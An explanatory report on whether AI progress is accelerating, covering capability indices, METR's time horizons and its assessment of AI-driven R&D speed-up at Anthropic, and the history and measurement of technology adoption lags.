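GPT-4 scored 126.2 points in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, a gain of 2.2 points a year. From o1-preview, at 135.8 points in September 2024, to Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 in June 2026, scores rose by 15.4 points a year, nearly seven times as fast. Epoch AI collected these data just before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so they don't include it.

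| Baseline | Earlier pace, points a year | Later pace, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.2 | 15.4 | 6.9× |
| Line through non-reasoning records | 6.4 | 14.2 | 2.2× |
| Bent line through all records since December 2021 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9× |
| Gopher to GPT-4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 0.9× |

In the first and last rows, the later pace covers o1-preview to Claude Fable 5. The last baseline uses an older version of the index that includes models from before 2023. In that version, Gopher, from December 2021, has 104.0 points and GPT-4 has 125.8, so the frontier rose slightly faster between them than it has since September 2024.

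Most of the variation comes from GPT-4, which was far better than earlier models and wasn't clearly improved on for about a year. The earlier period therefore looks slow if the baseline starts with GPT-4 and fast if it ends with it. Both two-model comparisons are also imprecise. The 90% intervals are 121 to 130 points for GPT-4 and 124 to 131 for GPT-4o, so the true gain between them could have been much larger than 2.6 points, or zero. Few benchmarks cover the models of 2021, and Gopher's interval spans 27 points. The two middle rows are more reliable because they use more models, so the best estimate is about a twofold speed-up.

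### METR's doubling times

METR's results depend on the starting date in the same way. In January, METR (2026) published version 1.1 of its time horizons, with three doubling times for the 50% horizon.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth a year | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 4.1 |

The horizon has doubled 2.2 times as often since 2024 as over the whole period. The whole period includes the recent fast years, so the contrast with the years before 2024 alone would be greater. But when Epoch AI looked for a change in the growth rate in an older version of the data, it found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

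Some of the difference comes from METR's choice of tasks. For version 1.1, METR expanded its task set and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models themselves had not changed. In the old version, the horizon grew 26-fold between the two models, from 5.4 to 137 minutes over 877 days, or one doubling every 187 days. In the new version, it grew 61-fold, or one doubling every 148 days. Most of the new estimates lie within the uncertainty of the old ones, but the trend can easily become steeper when early estimates fall and later ones rise.

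In March 2026 METR corrected its fitting method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction has little effect on the trend. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubled 7.8 times between January 2024 and the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Taking 20% off the last value removes 0.3 doublings and lengthens the doubling time to about 93 days.

The lack of long tasks is a bigger problem. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, METR has few failures to use in estimating the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR first estimated this length at 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. The upper end is eleven times the lower, which equals ten months of progress at an 89-day doubling time.

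METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, already had a horizon of about 12 hours, so at the recent pace the frontier would have passed 16 hours within six weeks. METR called its estimates from June 2026 not robust, and it doesn't appear to have published any since. The time horizon therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026. Critics have also fitted an S-curve to METR's earlier data.

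### Capability has no natural unit

All these growth rates assume that equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of progress. Critics object that nothing justifies this assumption. Physical theory supports the temperature scale, but no theory determines how much better one model is than another.

The ECI uses a logistic function to relate benchmark scores to capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first rise count for about three times as much as the second. Both functions fit the scores equally well, so the scores alone don't determine which scale is right. Switching between them would probably change the overall trend little, but both measure only success at benchmarks, and equal steps on either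 scale may correspond to quite unequal gains in practical ability.

Changing the scale of the axis can make a smooth curve straight. A time horizon that doubles at fixed intervals curves upwards when plotted in minutes, is straight on a logarithmic axis, and flattens out if one takes the logarithm again. The horizon more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, so measured in minutes that step was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, though few people would describe a minor version that way.

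People's impressions aren't enough to show whether progress has sped up, either. Many were less impressed by the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the later step is nearly twice as large on Ho and colleagues' scale. They suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and that their scores for the oldest models may be unreliable.

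A sharp bend survives the objection better than a smooth curve does. Let y(t) be capability on one scale and f(y) the same capability on another. On the new scale, the rate of progress is

f′(y) · y′(t),

where y′(t) is the rate on the old scale and f′(y) depends only on the level reached. Just before and just after a bend, the level is the same, so f′(y) is too. Both rates change by the same factor and their ratio stays as it was. If the pace suddenly doubles, it doubles on every smoothly related scale. This protects only the change at the bend itself, and averages over two years on either side still depend on the scale. With 17 models and an interval of 17 months for its date, the bend of 2024 is also not especially sharp.

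Comparisons of when models reached the same level don't depend on how the scale is spaced. By Epoch AI's scores, o1-mini reached 136.6 points in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed that level until GPT-4.5 did in February 2025, five and a half months later. However, the two models' scores are close enough for measurement error to matter.

### Do the measures confirm each other?

The ECI and the mathematics index provide overlapping evidence of a speed-up, because three of the index's main sources, FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and the OTIS mock exam, are also part of the ECI. METR's horizon is based on its own tasks, so its agreement with the ECI is stronger evidence. Ho and colleagues found that the capability score explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But a correlation across all models mainly shows that the two measures rank models similarly, and the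 same distortion could still affect both.

Each measure joins easy tests to hard ones, which is a likely source of error. Of the 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list, 22 appeared after 8 April 2024, the date of the bend, and none in the four and a half months before it. Many of the new ones test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which suits reasoning models. If they also separate models more sharply than the formula allows for, an equal improvement raises scores more after 2024 than before. METR's horizon may have a similar join, because the best models mastered the very short SWAA tasks and moved on to the longer HCAST tasks around the same time.

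The formula estimates a slope for each benchmark, which should correct for most of this if the logistic curve is right. WeirdML, a single test that doesn't involve combining benchmarks, showed no acceleration. We would expect that result if the speed-up were a distortion, or if it were real but limited to skills that developers trained for.

Training models specifically for the tests doesn't seem to explain much. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that developers publish results for with ones they don't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two and a half months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant.

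Comparing two DeepSeek models gives better evidence that the jump was real. DeepSeek released V3, a non-reasoning model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model trained from the same base, less than a month later. R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI, and the models' 90% intervals don't overlap. New benchmarks can't explain this difference because the models were released so close together. METR's original estimates also put R1 ahead, with a horizon of 27 minutes against 18. That is a rise of about 1.5×, whereas a gain of 6.6 ECI points would normally correspond to 2.8×, but METR's figures are uncertain enough to be consistent with either. If the smaller gain is right, the ECI overstates the benefit of reasoning for METR's kind of software work. A pair of models can't show whether progress after the jump was faster, because that requires a series of models released over several years.

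## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI companies use their own models to write code, suggest experiments and analyse results, so each model may help them build the next one sooner. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), AI systems design their successors without human help. A weaker version of this feedback could already have raised the pace of progress. Epoch AI's data on public models show no sign of a speed-up since September 2024, but METR has found a recent one at Anthropic and thinks AI caused most of it.

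### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and code output. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

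METR found that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models appear to have gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

That interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, Rodriguez points out that most of these results were near two.

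METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate draws partly on evidence METR could not publish, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Members of the team disagreed, but most came to accept the doubling. They had not expected it, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute.

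The AECI may exaggerate the speed-up because it focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to verify. METR also sees reasons to think that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, in which case a return to a normal pace would look like acceleration. But the index can also miss real gains. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in mathematics scores, even though AI systems have begun to solve mathematics problems that had been unsolved for decades.

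The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scores show a speed-up of only about 1.4 times after allowing for a one-off jump from a larger training run. Claude Mythos, one of Anthropic's 2026 models, came from a much bigger run than its predecessors, and bigger runs usually bring such a jump in ability. The bigger run doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding that training compute had not grown faster, because compute can rise in large steps while its average growth rate stays the same. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. Outsiders can't check this because they can examine only the scores.

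### How METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, then without AI's help it would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

METR reached the 80% by judgement rather than experiment. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and it weighed the other explanations. Those include a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough, which Rodriguez says may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

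Part of the evidence that AI contributed to the speed-up is its timing. The speed-up began in October 2025, around when Claude became good enough to write code on its own for hours. However, METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. The interviews also support a role for AI. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

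Staff also gave much higher estimates in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service. Users of its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's.

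In February, METR (2026) warned that developers' reports of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. Its early 2025 experiment found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. In a later experiment, AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and 4% for new recruits, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero. Developers also kept some tasks out of the later experiment, possibly the ones where AI helped most. In May, METR (2026) found that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

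It's also unclear what a productivity multiple means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a strict definition for an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Under this definition, AI would help Anthropic as much as if every technical employee, without AI, could do four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking. The essay calls a gain of that size very unlikely. People who answer a quick poll may be thinking only of their coding.

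Outsiders can't check how METR weighed the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR says the public must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

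### Why the public frontier still looks steady

METR's result seems to contradict Epoch AI's steady 14 points a year for the ECI frontier, but the two cover different models.

Epoch AI tracks models that companies have released. METR's data include three unreleased models (Models 2, 3 and 4), which finished training between July and October 2026 and are better than any public model. These unreleased models make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this, as thezvi points out. If Anthropic releases its models some months after training them, public data will also show a speed-up some months late.

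The other difference is between one laboratory and the whole field. A company behind the frontier can speed up for some time without making the frontier advance any faster. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year, and a company five points behind it speeds up from 10 points a year to 19 (invented figures). The company has nearly doubled its pace, but it needs a year to catch up, and until then the frontier still rises 14 points a year.

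METR found a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 was catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparing them makes Anthropic's look worse than they are.

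Anthropic can't keep catching up for long, because its Claude Fable 5 already set the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026. If Anthropic keeps its new pace and releases the resulting models, the public frontier should rise faster. At 1.4 times the present rate, it would rise about 20 points a year and be nearly six points above the old trend after one year. The 90% intervals for individual models can be wider than that gap, so even a real change could take a year or longer to confirm. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli has already tried to check METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

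### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic has a reason to measure the effect because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and to monitor its own AI development more closely.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less sure of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further improvement. In the more ambiguous private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought the true value was more likely to be lower than higher, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR calculated 1.97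 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The next figures came from system cards, the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. According to thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR then arrived at 1.9 because it could include newer, unreleased models. These figures don't show that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks, because the first is a minimum and the other two come from different sets of models.

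On the day METR published its assessment, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of how fast it was progressing and where it stood under the safety policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries the full statement. Rodriguez reports that soon afterwards, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic stated that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

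METR's central figures imply that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it used to, but only 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. The August report used the second comparison, research with and without AI, and 1.7 is below two. At the upper end of METR's range, a threefold speed-up with AI still responsible for 80% of the increase gives 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1 times, which is just above two.

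### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic reported in June that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. But research doesn't speed up as much as coding does, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret the results.

If coding takes a share s of researchers' time and becomes g times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, their work as a whole speeds up by

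1 / ((1 − s) + s/g).

If coding is half of the job and g = 8, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625) ≈ 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the speedup could not exceed two.

In September, Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. By the same formula, if that 26% of the work took people no time, they would finish the whole 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain would have to come from help with the work that people still lead. That fits what staff told METR about AI speeding up research mainly as an assistant.

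Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, thinks the code figures imply a larger increase in output than this formula suggests. If coding always required a fixed proportion of other work and took half of engineers' time, they could produce at most twice as much code, because the other work would then take up all their time. Since they produce eight times as much, they must be using code to replace some of the other work. For example, if time spent on other work stays the same and output grows with the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

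Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output under all the standard economic models considered. This assumes that each new line of code is as useful as an old one. If half of the new code had no value, the eightfold figure would fall to fourfold, and the same calculation would give √4 = 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

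Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Suppose that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' output and on compute for experiments, and that AI changes only the first. If researchers produce u times as much, algorithms and data then improve √u times as fast. Using the earlier estimates that training compute grows 5× a year and that algorithms and data add 6×, and assuming that capability rises with the logarithm of their product, the pace of capability changes by a factor of

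(ln 5 + √u · ln 6) / (ln 5 + ln 6).

| Assumption | Researchers' output, u | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 8× as fast, half of the job | 1.8× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 8× as much code, replacing other work | 2.8× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Staff estimates for Mythos 5 | about 6× | 2.4× | 1.8× |
| Staff estimates in October | about 12× | 3.5× | 2.3× |

An eightfold gain in coding speed therefore makes capability rise only about 20% faster. Estimates made before METR's assessment were similar. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times faster, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. Even if that speed-up applied to all research work, capability would rise only 14% faster under the formula. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from advanced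 AI, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After reading METR's assessment, he said he had been seriously wrong.

The formula also shows how much AI would have to contribute to double the pace of capability growth by itself. As before, doubling the pace requires effective compute to grow 900× a year. If training compute still grew 5× a year, algorithms and data would have to supply 180× instead of 6×, which is 2.9 times the earlier rate on a logarithmic scale. Researchers would then need to produce 2.9², or about 8.4, times as much. If experiments needed no extra compute, producing 2.9 times as much would be enough.

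Faster coding alone probably can't explain METR's result. If the result is right, AI must be helping with much more of the research than writing code, or shortages of compute for experiments matter less than the formula assumes. By this arithmetic, the staff's estimate of 12 times is high enough to account for a doubling, but it isn't good evidence, because the square root is an assumption and few of the people polled are likely to have had Redwood Research's strict definition in mind.

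### Whether the feedback will strengthen

A single doubling of the pace doesn't mean it will keep doubling. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a model of whether AI could speed up research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. The answer depends on whether AI becomes more helpful faster than the remaining problems become harder.

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes research 20% more productive, but that the next doubling takes 30% more work because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Each doubling then takes 1.3 / 1.2 ≈ 1.08 times as long as the one before, so progress slows down even though AI is becoming more useful. If the two percentages are swapped, each doubling takes about 0.92 times as long as the one before, and progress keeps speeding up.

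The second case leads to an impossible result if it continues. At 6× a year, the first doubling takes 4.6 months, and all later doublings, however many, fit into about five years. Long before then, a limit such as the supply of chips or the time an experiment takes would have to slow progress. Swapping 20% and 30% is enough to change the result from slowing down to speeding up without limit, and nobody has measured either quantity well.

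METR looked for limits that could stop progress at Anthropic within the next 12 months and found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments. Its view changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in the result. It also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently. But AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic described early "signs of life".

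Several commentators expect the feedback to strengthen soon. Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data on AI-led research and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Rodriguez describes how the time needed for two years of progress could shrink from one year to six months, then to three months and then to six weeks. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

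These forecasts require repeated speed-ups, and METR's published data can't yet distinguish those from a single one. The period since October 2025 covers about a year, and the three newest models finished training within about four months of each other. The data are barely enough to estimate one change of slope, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and splitting the year in half to look for a second change would give even less precise results. Todd's extrapolation has another problem, because a share can't exceed 100% and the last few tasks to be automated may be the ones that take people longest.

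## Timing the path from invention to widespread use

AI companies can use a new model in their own research within days of training it. Everyone else has to hear about it, get access, learn what it is good for and change how they work. Earlier technologies took about four decades on average just to reach a country. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, seems to be spreading much faster. But its adoption lag could be from two and a half years to more than nine, depending on which event counts as the invention and how much use counts as widespread.

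### When the clock starts and stops

Generative AI has at least three plausible starting dates. Google researchers published the Transformer design in June 2017, OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) traces programs that reply in ordinary language back to ELIZA, an imitation psychotherapist from the 1960s. Counting from ELIZA would make the lag between invention and widespread use about sixty years.

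The end date is just as much a matter of choice. The share of Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI passed 50% in the second quarter of 2025, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). A Gallup poll found that by February 2026, half of US employees had used AI in their jobs at least once in the previous year. In August 2026, still only 22% of US firms used AI.

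| Clock starts with | Half of US adults aged 18–64 | Half of US employees, at work | Half of US firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | 7.9 years | 8.7 years | more than 9 years |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 5.0 years | 5.7 years | more than 6 years |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | more than 3.5 years |

A comparison between technologies needs the same kind of starting date for each, though no starting date is correct for every purpose. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming start from each technology's first mass-market product, in 1981 for the personal computer (PC) and 2022 for generative AI. An early version of the study put PC use at 20% three years after launch. Generative AI had reached 45% by late 2024, after two years.

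Economists who study the long history of technology usually date the PC to 1973, when it was a laboratory machine. From that date, PCs took eleven years to reach 20% adoption, while generative AI reached 45% seven years after the Transformer was introduced. Generative AI spread faster whether both technologies are dated from the laboratory or from the first product. Using the laboratory date for the PC and the product date for AI would greatly exaggerate the gap.

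Estimates of adoption also depend on how often someone must use a tool to count as a user. A survey that asks only whether people use generative AI lets them decide whether trying it once counts. In late 2024, 45% of working-age adults said they used it, while 27% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week and only 10% used it every workday.

### Two centuries of adoption lags

The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn made the best-known estimates of adoption lags, using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) found that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Their 2008 draft gave an average of 47 years and a median of 35. The average was higher than the median because some lags were very long.

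These lags don't measure the time until a certain share of people use something. The data record how much of a technology a country uses, such as the tonnage of its steamships or the number of its computers. Use grows very fast just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so the shape of the curve shows roughly when it arrived. In simplified form,

ln(use) = a + b · t + c · ln(t − τ − D),

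where t is the year, τ the year of invention and D the adoption lag. The number a shows how intensively the country uses the technology, and b is its long-run growth rate. The last term adds c / (t − τ − D) to the growth rate, which is c/5 five years after arrival but only c/20 after twenty years. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore points to a recent arrival.

The method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These dates are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years after the first American steamboat patent in 1788. The method works only where the data include the bend in the curve, and it gave plausible and precise results for about two-thirds of country-technology pairs.

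*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
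| Internet | 1983 | 6 |

Adoption lags fell by about 1.06% for each year later that a technology was invented, halving about every 65 years. The decline seems to have been steady rather than accelerating, since Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend before and after 1950. Extending Comin and Mestieri's trend to 2017, when the Transformer was invented, gives a lag of eight or nine years. ChatGPT reached most countries about five and a half years after the Transformer, somewhat sooner than the trend implies. The internet was further ahead of the trend, with a lag of 6 years compared with an expected 12.

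The estimated decline may be too steep, because the older datasets end in the early 2000s. An invention from 1983 couldn't show a forty-year lag in them, so recent technologies appear only if they spread quickly. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo used data up to 2023 and added some slower technologies. They estimate average lags of 56 years for solar power, which they date to 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, which they date to a 1973 prototype.

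Fink and colleagues also report that lags have shortened much faster for technologies invented since 1990, by 5.7% for each later year of invention. But their data include only three such technologies, the second, third and fourth generations of mobile networks. Each generation could take over many of its predecessor's masts and customers, so this is weak evidence that technologies in general now spread faster.

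Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in poorer countries had moved closer to those in Western countries, but the gap in how intensively the two groups used each technology had widened. Their trend implies that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and one invented in 1920 only 33% as intensively.

Fink and colleagues find that this gap has closed for mobile networks, and that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones. But they measure use of these networks by counting the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so the result shows that the networks have spread widely, not that people use them equally.

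AI seems to follow the older pattern. Bengio and colleagues found that its use still varies widely between countries, even though a website can reach almost all of them at once.

### The electrification of factories

The electric motor is the standard example of a slow path from invention to widespread use. In 1990, economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) argued that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. But David found that in 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and that only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%.

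The delay had much to do with the design of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Because power was hard to carry over a distance, owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine. Many factories first adopted electricity by replacing the engine with a large electric motor and keeping the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work organised as before.

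The larger benefits came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and build lighter factories on a single floor. But this meant replacing buildings that were still usable, and engineers had to learn how to design the new ones. Many owners waited until the old plant wore out or they needed to expand. Electricity became cheaper in the meantime.

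The lag here also depends on the end point chosen. Electric motors took 18 years from 1881 to reach about 5% of factory power and nearly 40 to reach half. David didn't pick an unusually slow example, since Comin and Mestieri's average lag for electricity, 47 years, is close to their average for all technologies. But later technologies spread faster, and most of them didn't require new buildings. The electric motor's history shows why a useful invention can take decades to change how people work, but it doesn't show that AI will take as long.

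### Charts of "years to 50 million users"

Popular charts of how long products took to reach 50 million users suggest that adoption now takes almost no time. A common version gives 75 years for the telephone, 38 for radio, 13 for television and 4 for the internet. Newer versions add phone games, which took weeks, and ChatGPT, which by one widely quoted estimate reached 100 million users in two months.

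The threshold of 50 million has become much easier to reach as the population has grown. The United States had only about 50 million people in 1880, four years after Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone. Fifty million people were about 3.5% of the world's population then and are about 0.6% now.

The products also had very different requirements. A telephone customer needed a paid subscription, a wire to the house and an exchange at the other end, and the telephone was of little use until other people had one. ChatGPT was a free website for people who already had a computer or phone and an internet connection. Its fast start depended on decades of earlier spending on networks and devices, which the chart doesn't show.

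Easy access can greatly speed up adoption. Threads, a social network that Meta launched in 2023, had 100 million sign-ups within five days because people could join with their existing Instagram accounts. By this measure it spread about twelve times as fast as ChatGPT, although few people would call it the more important technology.

The starting dates are also inconsistent. The telephone's 75 years start from its invention, while the internet's 4 years start from the web's opening to the public in the early 1990s. The internet's figure rises to about 14 years if the count starts in 1983, the date Comin and Mestieri use.

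The charts also make newer technologies appear to spread faster by comparing old infrastructure with new apps and by leaving out apps that failed and recent technologies that spread slowly, such as solar panels and electric cars. A fairer chart would show the share of a fixed population that uses each technology at least weekly, with the same kind of starting date for each.

### How many Americans use AI

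Surveys come closer to this standard, but their results vary widely because their questions differ. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults about chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees conducted in the same month. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) includes a smaller poll on how often people use AI at work, and Edison Research at SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) covers use in the past week.

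| Survey | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | Adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI at all | Second quarter of 2026 | 62% |
| Edison Research at SSRS | Adults who used an AI platform in the past week | May 2026 | 65% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI in their job at all | February 2026 | 50% |
| Gallup | Employees who use it at least a few times a week | February 2026 | 28% |
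| Gallup | Employees who use it daily | February 2026 | 13% |
| Pew Research Center | Employed adults who use chatbots for tasks at work | February 2026 | 38% |
| NORC | People who use AI at work daily | November 2025 | 23% |

In February 2026, the share of American workers who used AI was 50%, 38%, 28% or 13%, depending on the definition. A writer who quoted different surveys for different dates could make AI use appear to quadruple or fall to a quarter. Gallup's and NORC's figures for daily use also disagree, although their questions look similar. NORC polled only 1,090 adults, but sample size alone can't explain a ten-point gap.

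The series from Bick and colleagues is the most useful for measuring change because they have asked the same questions every quarter since 2024. Employed people answer separate questions about using AI in their job and outside it, and they count as users if they answer yes to either.

| Quarter | Share using generative AI | Rise over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 44.6% | – |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 51.9% | – |
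| Third quarter of 2025 | 54.5% | 9.9 points |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 61.8% | 9.9 points |

The share has grown by about ten points a year in both periods, so adoption has been fast but has not accelerated. Use at work has grown less evenly. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, it fell from 33% to 31% in late 2024, then rose to about 41% by November 2025.

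Other figures suggest that AI use surged in 2026. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports that weekly use in the Edison survey rose from 52% in February to 65% in May, adding 36 million people. At that pace, every American adult would be using AI weekly by early 2027.

The Edison surveys had only about 1,000 respondents each, so the margin of error on the change is at least four points, which is larger than the 3.9-point rise Bick and colleagues measured from the first to the second quarter. Edison's figure for weekly use is also higher than Bick and colleagues' figure for any use of generative AI, even though Edison includes people over 64, who tend to use it less. The most likely explanation is the wording of the questions, since someone who talks to a chatbot every day may not think of it as "generative AI".

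### The changed Census question

The Census Bureau surveys firms instead of people. It originally asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. Late that year the bureau changed the question to cover AI in any business function, so a bakery using a chatbot for its advertising would now count. With the new question, the share was about 18% at the end of 2025 and 22% eight months later.

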